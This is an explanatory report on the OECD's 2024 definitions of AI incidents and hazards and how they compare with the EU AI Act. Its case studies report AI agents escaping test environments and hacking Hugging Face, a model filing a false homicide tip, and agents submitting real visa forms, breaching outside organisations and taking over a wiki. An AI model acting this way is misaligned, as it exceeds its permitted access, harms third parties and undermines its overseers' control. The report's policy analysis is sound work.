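# The OECD's 2024 definitions of AI incidents and AI hazards

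## Why and how the OECD wrote the definitions

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), by Karine Perset and Luis Aranda, is a twenty-page paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic organisation that had 38 member countries at the time. It proposes definitions for five kinds of event. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and an AI hazard is one in which it plausibly could. Each has a "serious" version, and the most severe serious incidents are called AI disasters.

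The OECD wrote the definitions so that reports of AI failures from different sources could be combined. Regulators, companies and researchers all want to learn from these failures, but most happen somewhere else, so they depend on other people's reports. They can pool those reports only if the writers counted the same kind of thing. On 5 May 2024, the day before the OECD's paper came out, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 657 incidents and another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The AIID includes real-world harms and near harms that AI systems caused. The AIAAIC includes "incidents and controversies", and a controversy need not harm anyone. Part of the gap may be due to how hard each team looks, but nobody can say how much while the two collections define an entry differently.

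Reporting laws raise the same difficulty. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think it unclear whether EU law required the company to report it. A list of California's mandatory reports would omit an event that the EU has on file, so someone comparing the two lists could wrongly conclude that Europe had more incidents that year.

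### What the paper binds anyone to

The OECD's definitions of AI incidents and AI hazards are not legally binding. They appear in number 16 of the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, which falls outside the OECD's five categories of legal instruments. Decisions bind every member country that doesn't abstain, and international agreements bind their parties. Recommendations have no legal force, but they are a political commitment, and the OECD expects the countries that adhere to them to do their best to carry them out. The other two categories cover the outcome documents of ministerial meetings and assorted arrangements. The OECD calls the paper a "policy paper" on its library page and a "working paper" on another page.

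People still overstate the paper's standing. The Digital Safety Research Institute, two of whose researchers advised on the drafting, announced it as an OECD "recommendation", which would carry much more weight. Perset and Aranda are more careful, labelling each definition "draft" in its heading and calling it a "working definition" in the text below. The paper is more than two officials' opinion, because national delegations commented on it before an OECD committee approved it, but no government committed to anything by allowing its publication.

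All five definitions also use the term "AI system", which the paper does not define. The OECD defines it in its 2019 *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Member countries approved a new definition in November 2023, which the OECD (2024) explains in a memorandum. An AI system is now a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input ...", such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems differ in how autonomous they are and in how much they adapt after deployment. The OECD counts both machine learning and older knowledge-based methods as AI. Chatbots, face-recognition cameras and self-driving cars all meet the definition.

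*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), the preparatory survey for the 2024 paper, reports a concern from the OECD's workshops about "smart contracts". These programs trade cryptocurrency automatically, often without any recognised AI technique. They can do much the same damage as an AI trading system, but a strict reading of "AI system" excludes them. The 2024 paper still covers only AI systems.

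### From the first workshops to publication

OECD experts had worked on AI risk and incidents since 2020, but the definition itself goes back to 2022. In March of that year, the OECD discussed an incident tracker in Singapore with the local regulator and companies including Google, Microsoft, several banks and the operator of Changi Airport. In July an expert group saw a "strawman", a rough first version to criticise, and informal workshops followed on 19 July and 11 August. The European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AIID took part.

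The notes that Perset and colleagues published from these meetings show that participants settled little. They agreed that a definition should somehow cover events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm. They doubted that everyone would ever accept one short definition of "harm", and suggested a process for judging it case by case. They disagreed about human rights. Several wanted to count infringements for which there was legal precedent, while others warned that a violation of rights may cause no tangible harm. Participants also argued that if the law forces companies to report, companies may volunteer less, and that near misses would be the first events they stopped reporting.

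In November 2022 the OECD's staff took a concept note to the Working Party on AI Governance, where national delegations sit. The note's working definition of an AI incident was an event where the development or use of an AI system either harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. Another version from the same period has the word "allegedly" in square brackets, which usually mark wording that drafters haven't settled. The 2024 text omits the word. This matters to anyone who works from press reports, which often contain only allegations. The AIID's guide for editors does include allegations, defining an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

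An Expert Group on AI Incidents took over in January 2023. Its four co-chairs were Irina Orssich of the European Commission, which had proposed the EU's AI Act; Elham Tabassi of NIST, the US standards agency; Mark Latonero of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and Marko Grobelnik of the Jozef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Slovenia. Kevin Paeth, who had worked on the AIID, did the initial research and drafting, and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, gave comments.

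The stocktaking came out in October 2023 and gave the drafters a comparison of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Perset and Aranda led the writing of the definitions. The expert group and the working party both discussed the text in November 2023 and February 2024. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved it by written procedure on 14 March 2024, one day after the European Parliament adopted the AI Act, whose wording the drafters had been following. The OECD published it on 6 May.

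### What older safety fields mean by the words

People in aviation and nuclear power have reported mishaps for decades, but the two fields' vocabularies contradict each other, which made it hard for the OECD to borrow from them.

"Hazard" is the least disputed term. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets out how to write about safety in technical standards, defines it as a "potential source of harm", and most other standards in the stocktaking define it similarly. Guide 51 also has a separate term, "hazardous event", for an event that can cause harm. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events", which is closer to Guide 51's "hazardous event" than to its "hazard".

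Fields disagree much more about what "incident" means. Under US aviation rules, an incident is "an occurrence other than an accident" that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". It need not harm anyone, and an event that kills someone is classed as an accident instead. The international scale for nuclear events classes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents. The International Electrotechnical Commission calls an incident that causes harm an accident and one that causes none a near miss. NIST's cybersecurity framework, by contrast, uses "incident" only for an event that has had an impact on an organisation. Summing up the technical standards, Perset and colleagues write that incidents usually have the potential to cause harm and may or may not do so.

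The meaning of "serious incident" varies most between fields. The EU's regulation on air accidents defines it as an incident with "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". Two airliners that miss each other by a few metres would be a clear case, even if no passenger is hurt. In the EU's regulation on medical devices, the term covers a patient's death or a serious decline in health, as well as events that only "might have led" to either. In the stocktaking's own examples from aviation and nuclear power, a serious incident ranks below an accident, although the stocktaking describes the two terms as equivalent most of the time.

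The OECD used "incident" for events where harm has happened and "hazard" for everything that stopped short of harm, so a near miss with an AI system is a hazard, whereas a near miss in aviation is an incident. It didn't use "accident" at all, and the stocktaking gives a decent reason for leaving it out. The word suggests that nobody meant the harm, but people use AI systems on purpose to make deepfakes or to watch employees in secret, and other people attack the systems themselves. Cybersecurity had settled on "incident" for similar reasons, and both the AIID and the drafts of the AI Act already used the word.

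### Risk, potential harm and actual harm

Because the older terms conflict, the 2024 paper starts one step further back, with harm, and asks whether the harm has happened yet.

Potential harm is harm that might occur, and people usually express it as a risk. Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In their example, moving a chemical plant from open country to the middle of a city makes an explosion no more likely, but the risk rises because an explosion would hurt far more people. This sense of risk is narrower than the one in some of the standards they surveyed. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be positive. Actual harm is a risk that has materialised. Potential harm goes with hazards and actual harm with incidents, and the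 rest of the classification depends on this distinction.

The stocktaking uses the example of a self-driving car. If a model on sale has a known defect, that is a hazard. If one of these cars fails to stop at a junction and hits nothing, that is a near miss, and if it injures someone, it is an incident. The experts first wanted to keep these three categories separate, with "severe incident" as a fourth and highest level. They later counted near misses as hazards because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close enough to causing harm to be a near miss. The concern is fair, but the labels no longer distinguish a car that has failed in traffic from a defective one in a showroom.

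The stocktaking also proposed that a serious hazard must have a "high probability" of leading to a serious incident. The 2024 paper drops that condition and requires only that the hazard "could plausibly lead" to one. Risk depends on both severity and probability, but the OECD ranks events by severity alone and considers probability only in deciding whether harm is plausible. Suppose one fault has a one-in-ten chance of killing somebody and another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Anyone who finds both outcomes plausible has to call both faults serious AI hazards, although a risk manager would give the first more attention.

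The OECD saw early that severity is also hard to define. Descriptions in words are vague, while numerical thresholds are arbitrary and hard to apply across countries, since the same amount in US dollars means different things in different economies. The 2024 paper sets no numerical threshold and lets each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means.

### Two aims that pull apart

The paper's stated purpose is to "foster international interoperability" while leaving each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Interoperability here means that a report from one country can be understood in another and combined with reports collected there. Leaving jurisdictions this freedom makes sense because several governments were already preparing their own reporting rules, and few would probably have adopted a definition that determined what they had to regulate.

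How badly the aims conflict depends on how countries use their freedom. If one country collects only serious incidents and its neighbour also collects hazards, the neighbour's total will be larger, but anyone can remove the extra classes and compare the rest, as long as each report is labelled correctly. If both collect serious incidents, but one calls an injury serious after a night in hospital and the other only when it causes permanent disability, their figures won't be comparable even though the labels match. Sorting the reports afterwards won't fix this unless they describe the injury itself. The 2024 paper permits both kinds of difference. The first does little harm, but the second does real damage to comparisons of serious events, which are the ones governments most want to compare.

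Timing was part of the case for the project. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) argues that countries should align their reporting before they build their schemes, because doing it afterwards would be costly and inefficient. Some of that opportunity has already passed. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance with its own term, the "super intelligence control incident". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the term means an AI agent has taken significant actions nobody instructed and has compromised the controls its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Hoefer's example is a model from the AI company Anthropic that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the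 real form on a live State Department website. Such runs filed 20 incomplete visa applications in total, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident under the American guidance, but it would be an AI hazard at most under the OECD's definitions, because it is hard to name anyone it harmed.

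## What counts as an incident, a hazard or a disaster

### The parts of the incident definition

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as a case that has an event, a cause, a link and a harm.

An incident or hazard can be an "event, circumstance or series of events". "Circumstance" covers lasting conditions, such as a benefits system that underpays one group of claimants for years without visibly breaking down. "Series of events" lets an investigator treat many small failures as one case.

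The harm in an AI incident must result from the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems". A system can do harm while working as designed, as when a stalker uses a face-recognition service to identify a stranger. That counts as use, because the paper's clarifications extend the word to unintended purposes and to misuse, deliberate or not. "Development" covers harm done before release. Perset and Aranda's example is training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. "One or more" covers harm from interactions between AI systems, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If two landlords' pricing agents push up rents between them, the event can count as an incident without proof of which agent was at fault. Stealing a model from its developer's servers probably isn't an AI incident in itself, because the loss of property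 doesn't result from any AI system's development, use or malfunction.

The definition requires that the cause "directly or indirectly leads to" the harm. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist causes harm directly, while a chatbot's bad medical advice causes harm indirectly, when someone follows it.

The harm must fall under one of four headings, (a) to (d). The clarifications assign several disputed kinds of harm to them:

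| Harm | Disputed cases that belong here |
|---|---|
| (a) Injury or harm to people's health | Psychological harm, including harm to mental health |
| (b) Disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption of finance or elections, in countries that treat these as critical |
| (c) Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Damage to a person's reputation; hate speech; false information; violations of authors' rights |
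| (d) Harm to property, communities or the environment | Financial loss; damage to an organisation's reputation; violations of industrial property rights; harm to elections, in countries that don't treat them as critical infrastructure |

Some of these assignments are odd. If an AI-written story falsely accuses a bank and its director of fraud, the damage to the director's reputation counts as a harm to rights, and the damage to the bank's counts as a harm to property. One country could record an attempt to mislead voters as harm to infrastructure, while another could record the same attempt as harm to communities. Both cases are AI incidents however the harm is classified, but comparing countries by type of harm will show differences that aren't real.

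### Hazards, serious events and disasters

The definition of an AI hazard lists the same causes and the same four harms as that of an AI incident, but a hazard only "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Hazards include near misses, as well as faults in a system's design, its training or the setting in which people use it, at any stage of the system's life cycle.

A serious AI incident involves a more severe form of one of the four harms. For health, that means a death or serious harm. Rights violations and harm to property, communities or the environment must be "serious", while disruption of critical infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible". Taken literally, "irreversible" is a very strict condition. If an AI system shut down a power grid for a week and engineers then restored it, the disruption would have been reversible. The blackout would qualify as serious only if it also caused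 one of the other harms, such as deaths, as a blackout that long probably would.

An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that also disrupts how a community or society functions and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources. Perset and Aranda based this definition on those of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. A disaster can be local and immediate, or widespread and long-lasting. Because the definition includes the words "may test", a serious AI incident that disrupts a town can be a disaster even if the town barely manages to cope.

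Every AI disaster is a serious AI incident, and every serious AI incident is an AI incident. Serious AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster, are a subset of AI hazards. The definitions divide actual harm into three levels but potential harm into only two, so a fault that could kill one patient and a fault that could paralyse a country's hospitals are both serious AI hazards. The definition of a serious AI hazard adds the disruption of a society as a fifth harm, (e). This probably doesn't widen the category, since anything that could lead to a disaster could already lead to a serious incident.

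### One faulty tool in all five categories

Suppose a hospital is testing an AI tool that reads patients' records and recommends doses of a blood thinner. Engineers notice that it rounds doses up slightly, which is an AI hazard because it might leave some patients with bruises. They then find that it sometimes reads a weight in pounds as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. An overdose that large could kill, so this is a serious AI hazard.

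The hospital starts using the tool before anyone fixes it. A nurse notices a strange dose and throws the syringe away. This near miss is still a serious AI hazard, even though the tool has failed on a real patient. The next patient receives the injection, bleeds and recovers within a day. This is an AI incident. The tool only recommended the dose and a nurse gave it, but the definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. A third patient's death is a serious AI incident.

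Finally, the manufacturer installs the faulty version in every hospital in the country. Wards fill with bleeding patients, surgeons cancel operations and the government asks neighbouring countries for blood. This is an AI disaster because of the disruption, not the number of deaths. Fifty deaths spread over two years, in hospitals that otherwise ran normally, might never disrupt a community and would then count as a serious AI incident.

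Perset and Aranda write that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one, but they don't say how many. If the rounding error bruised ten thousand patients, countries might disagree about whether the whole series was serious. The paper also has no rule for faults that fit more than one category. After the first death, the tool is still running on other wards, so the same fault has caused a serious AI incident and remains a serious AI hazard.

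### Eleven dimensions of harm

Annex A of the paper lists eleven ways harms can differ: type, severity, scope (who or what suffers the harm), geographic scale, tangibility, quantifiability, materialisation (whether the harm has happened), reversibility, recurrence, impact and timeframe. The five definitions depend mostly on type, severity and materialisation. Reversibility matters only for infrastructure, and the definition of a disaster loosely involves scope and scale.

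The definitions therefore put very different events under one label. A chatbot that exposes one person's medical history and an algorithm that wrongly cuts benefits for 100,000 families are both AI incidents because they violate rights. Only a jurisdiction's judgement about seriousness could separate them. Perset and Aranda meant the eleven dimensions as a starting point for a reporting framework, and they describe defining clear categories for each as a further step.

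The annex also uses two words differently from the definitions. One of its sample severity scales runs from "hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "accident" and "catastrophe", as if a hazard were the mildest kind of harm. In the dosing example, though, the pounds-and-kilograms fault was a hazard far more worrying than an incident that caused a bruise would have been. The annex uses "indirect" for harm to a group, society or the environment rather than to individuals. In the definition of an AI incident, "indirectly" describes the chain of causes, so the annex doesn't help in deciding how long that chain may be.

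### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from 2026 is close to the line between hazard and incident. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

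The model filled in the tip form but left the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police in early October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

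The arguments for each label apply the 2024 wording to these facts and are not a ruling by the OECD. The case for "hazard" is that the tip injured nobody, accused nobody and broke nothing. It does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to Bonifacic's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic grouped it with several other unintended actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact". On this view the tip was a near miss, because if it had got through, detectives might have wasted hours on it or questioned an innocent person who lived nearby.

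The first argument for calling the event an "incident" is the cost to the police, who had to search their records and meet the company. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and the harm may be indirect. The clarifications also place false information under (c), and a false witness statement about a murder fits that description. Psychological harm counts too, and the police stressed that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A relative who read about the tip could well have been distressed, although none of the news reports mentions one who was.

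"Hazard" fits better than "incident". The police spent their time responding to the discovery, and the tip had not affected them before then. If time spent investigating counted as harm, almost every hazard would become an incident as soon as somebody looked into it. The false information in the tip is also a weak reason to call it an incident, because the clarification includes false information "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights". This tip deceived nobody and identified nobody, so it is hard to say whose rights it breached.

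Still, the label depends on luck. If a detective had spent one afternoon on the tip, the event would have been a small AI incident, even though the model would have done exactly the same thing.

### Objections to the wording

Critics can fairly complain that the 2024 paper sets no limit on "indirectly". Suppose a second hospital hears about the death in the dosing example and drops the tool, and a tired doctor there injures a patient by miscalculating a dose by hand. The tool's failure indirectly led to that injury, but few people would record it as an AI incident. Courts often limit liability in such cases by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, and the paper has no similar test. However, a narrower word would exclude too much, because many AI systems only give advice that a person then acts on. A definition limited to direct harm could leave out even the original dosing errors.

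"Plausibly" is harder to defend, because two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the label. They might disagree, for example, about whether to take safeguards into account. The Philadelphia tip had little chance of reaching a detective with the spam screening in place, but would have had a much higher chance without it. The OECD sometimes uses even looser language. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* summarises a hazard as an event where the development or use of an AI system is "potentially harmful", which could describe nearly any use of AI. The best defence of "plausibly" is that a numerical cut-off would be no better, since nobody can put a reliable probability on a kind of failure that has never happened. People who call a harm plausible at least have to explain how it would come about.

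*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, offers some evidence of how vague thresholds work in practice. It describes how the US road-safety regulator failed to make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Precise rules can also fail. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then didn't report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

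Those were legal duties, but the OECD's paper is non-binding, so leaving "serious" undefined doesn't help companies avoid any obligation. It could if a legislature copied the word into a reporting law without adding a threshold.

The definition of a hazard is also hard to reconcile with its clarifications. It defines a hazard as an "event, circumstance or series of events", yet the clarifications include "AI-related risks" that could lead to AI incidents. The word "circumstance" covers some of these, such as a fault in a hospital's software that hasn't yet caused harm. But the paper uses "risk" to mean a measure of how bad a hazard is, not another kind of hazard. This makes hazards harder to count, because a risk, unlike an event, may have no date or place. If 300 hospitals run the faulty dosing tool, the paper doesn't specify whether that is one hazard or 300.

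The hazard category is also very broad. It includes the case of the nurse who stops an overdose at the bedside, but it can also include much more remote possibilities. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a public database built automatically from news reports, has an entry titled *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026). In the chat it describes, Claude answered a hypothetical question by justifying killing a human to achieve its goal. Nobody was in danger, but according to the entry, such reasoning could lead to harm if the AI acted on it. In the OECD's defence, its experts had found no objective test of how close an event must come to harm to count as a near miss.

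### A rival definition based on effects

Wei and Heim define incidents differently, in a way that doesn't require anyone to measure how close an event came to harm. Their incidents include events that caused real-world harm ("harm events") and events that could have caused it but did not (near misses). Faults that have not yet produced such an event are "issues". An issue begins as a hazard, a condition of the system itself, and becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to an outside environment.

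Under this scheme, the dosing fault is an issue while engineers are testing the tool, and it produces an incident when the nurse catches the wrong dose. The Philadelphia tip is also an incident, because the model sent a real message to a real police website, even though no harm resulted. Whether an event counts as an incident therefore depends much less on luck. The AIID also counts near harms as incidents, so the OECD is the exception in excluding them.

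The effects-based definition is also vague, because "could have" is as open-ended as "plausibly". People would still argue about whether the hypothetical chat could have hurt anyone. Wei and Heim don't suggest that their definition is ideal or ready for use, and they wrote that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The term "control incident" in the US guidance of October 2026 avoids arguments about possible harm because it depends on an AI agent's conduct, not on harm.

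Wei and Heim also criticise official bodies for blurring different types of incident, citing the OECD's 2023 stocktaking as an example. They separate safety incidents from rights violations and from security incidents, in which outsiders attack the AI system, though they accept that one event can involve several types. Each type may need a different response, and most of the reporting systems they reviewed don't handle both safety and rights. Under the 2024 definition, a broken leg and a breach of labour law can both be AI incidents. Grouping them is defensible for a database, where users can filter by harms (a) to (d), but it would be a bigger problem for an agency that had to investigate every report.

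The choice between the two definitions would greatly affect the statistics. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures followed the same pattern, Wei and Heim's definition would cover more than five incidents for every one covered by the OECD's.

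## How the serious-incident definition compares with the EU AI Act and other laws

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), and some companies must legally report events that meet the definition. Perset and Aranda write that the OECD's term "serious AI incident" "aligns with" the EU term. They used the text that the European Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, which they printed in Annex B of their paper. The two definitions list four harms in the same order, but quite a few events would meet only one of them.

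### The two definitions side by side

*AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the Annex B wording, almost all of which the final Act keeps. One change that could matter is from the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure to its "management or operation".

| | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
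| (a) Health | Death, or serious harm to the health of one person or a group | Death, or serious harm to a person's health |
| (b) Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of its management or operation |
| (c) Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights |
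| (d) Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

Suppose an AI system permanently destroys a water company's maintenance records while the pumps keep running. This disrupts the company's management but not its operation. The final Act could cover this, but a strict reading of the OECD's "management and operation" would not. The OECD probably didn't intend to exclude such cases, since it was following a draft that the EU later corrected.

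The biggest difference concerns violations of rights, where the OECD requires a "serious" violation and the Act only an "infringement". If a recruitment tool rejects one applicant because of her ethnic origin, the employer has probably broken EU discrimination law, and that is a serious incident on a literal reading of the Act. Under the OECD definitions it is an AI incident, but it is a serious one only if somebody judges the violation serious. Regulators may well decide that the Act also covers only serious infringements, because the other three parts of its definition all use the word "serious" and a literal reading would require a great many reports.

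The OECD definition also adds labour and intellectual property rights, but this matters less than it seems to, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects workers' rest periods and intellectual property. Scheduling software that denies warehouse staff their legal rest could therefore fall under both definitions. A bigger difference is which laws count. The Act refers to obligations under "Union law", while the OECD definition refers to "applicable law", which includes purely national rules. The OECD could hardly have tied its definition to EU law, since its members include non-EU countries such as Japan and Mexico. If a country requires employers to announce shifts two weeks ahead and the software ignores this, the breach could be a serious incident under the OECD definition but not under the Act.

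The Act's definition of a serious incident does not include harm to communities. If AI-made videos turned two neighbourhoods against each other without hurting anyone or damaging anything, the OECD's definition could cover this as serious harm to a community. To classify it as a serious incident under the Act, an EU authority would have to find a breach of the law on fundamental rights, which might be difficult if the videos were merely offensive.

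The Act is also vaguer than the OECD about causes. It defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, but it doesn't define "incident", so the definition is partly circular. If a stalker uses a face-recognition service to identify a stranger, the service hasn't malfunctioned, and whether he has caused an "incident" depends on how an authority interprets the word. The OECD explicitly says that "use" includes misuse.

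Finally, the Act has no counterpart to the OECD's AI hazard. A serious incident must have led to harm, so a near miss doesn't qualify. The EU's medical device rules, by contrast, also count incidents that might have led to serious harm. Article 20 of the AI Act does require providers to inform the authorities when they learn that a high-risk system presents a risk, but that duty is separate from serious-incident reporting.

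### Who has to report, and how fast

Nobody has to do anything when an event meets the OECD's definition. When an event meets the EU's, deadlines start to run.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, along with safety-related AI in regulated products. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. According to Hennis, it must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

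The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is as open-ended as the OECD's, but a provider has to decide within days how far it reaches.

Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, must also report any serious incident they identify. They must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Hennis points out that the provider comes first because it is the one able to investigate the system. If a deployer can't reach the provider, it must follow Article 73 itself.

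Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models that can do many different tasks. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, has deadlines similar to Article 73's.

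The Code also comes closer than the Act to the OECD's idea of a hazard. Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code mentions them three times. Signatories draw on information about near misses when they identify risks, and they must reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest the risks are no longer acceptable. But they don't have to report each near miss to the AI Office, so this information may stay inside the company.

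The Code also tries to make reporting less frightening by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That helps protect a company's reputation, but the company still has a reason to read the definition narrowly, because reporting may lead to questions from an office that can fine it. According to Hennis, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

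### Draft guidance and postponed dates

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, after companies had asked for help. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague and that industry had widely criticised them. The draft is meant to clarify those terms, distinguish the duties of different operators, and explain how Article 73 fits with the EU's other reporting rules.

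The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when the reporting duty was due to begin. The Commission does not seem to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

The delay matters less because the EU has postponed the duty. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start of the rules for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) also gives a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Hennis concludes that the reporting duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply, while the one for general-purpose models does.

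The developers of the most advanced models have to apply Article 3(49) now, but the Commission's fullest explanation of it is a draft written for other companies.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" when disclosing it in July 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Two of OpenAI's models had broken out during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

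Under the OECD's wording this is an AI incident, even though the models were still being tested, because financial or reputational damage to Hugging Face counts as harm to property. It is a clearer case than the Philadelphia tip, since the models had compromised part of another company's infrastructure before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Each jurisdiction would decide whether the incident was serious. It was arguably also a serious AI hazard, since models that can break into one company's servers could plausibly do worse harm elsewhere.

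The Act has no category below serious incident, so Article 55 required a report only if the event was one. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. However, the Commission has said in non-binding guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the event, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

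If the models had exposed users' personal data, even a modest breach of EU data-protection law might have counted as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition covers infringements of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and it doesn't require the infringement to be serious.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applied at all. According to lawyers cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. It seems right as policy that an exemption for laboratory work shouldn't protect a company whose models are on somebody else's live servers, but a court would have to find that limit in the Act's text.

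OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta connect the notification with the Article 55 duty, but press accounts don't identify which of the four harms OpenAI relied on, if any. OpenAI may not have thought it had to notify the office, and may have done so to avoid an argument with a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine it.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking how many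 incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission can ask such questions without first deciding whether any of the events was a serious incident.

It is uncertain how the OECD would classify these events. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) describe "recent incidents" in which agents from several companies escaped their test environments. They link that phrase to an AIM entry of 8 October, but they may be using "incidents" in its everyday sense. The post also carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

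### Cases that OpenAI didn't report

Two other events give a better idea of where OpenAI draws the line. In May 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

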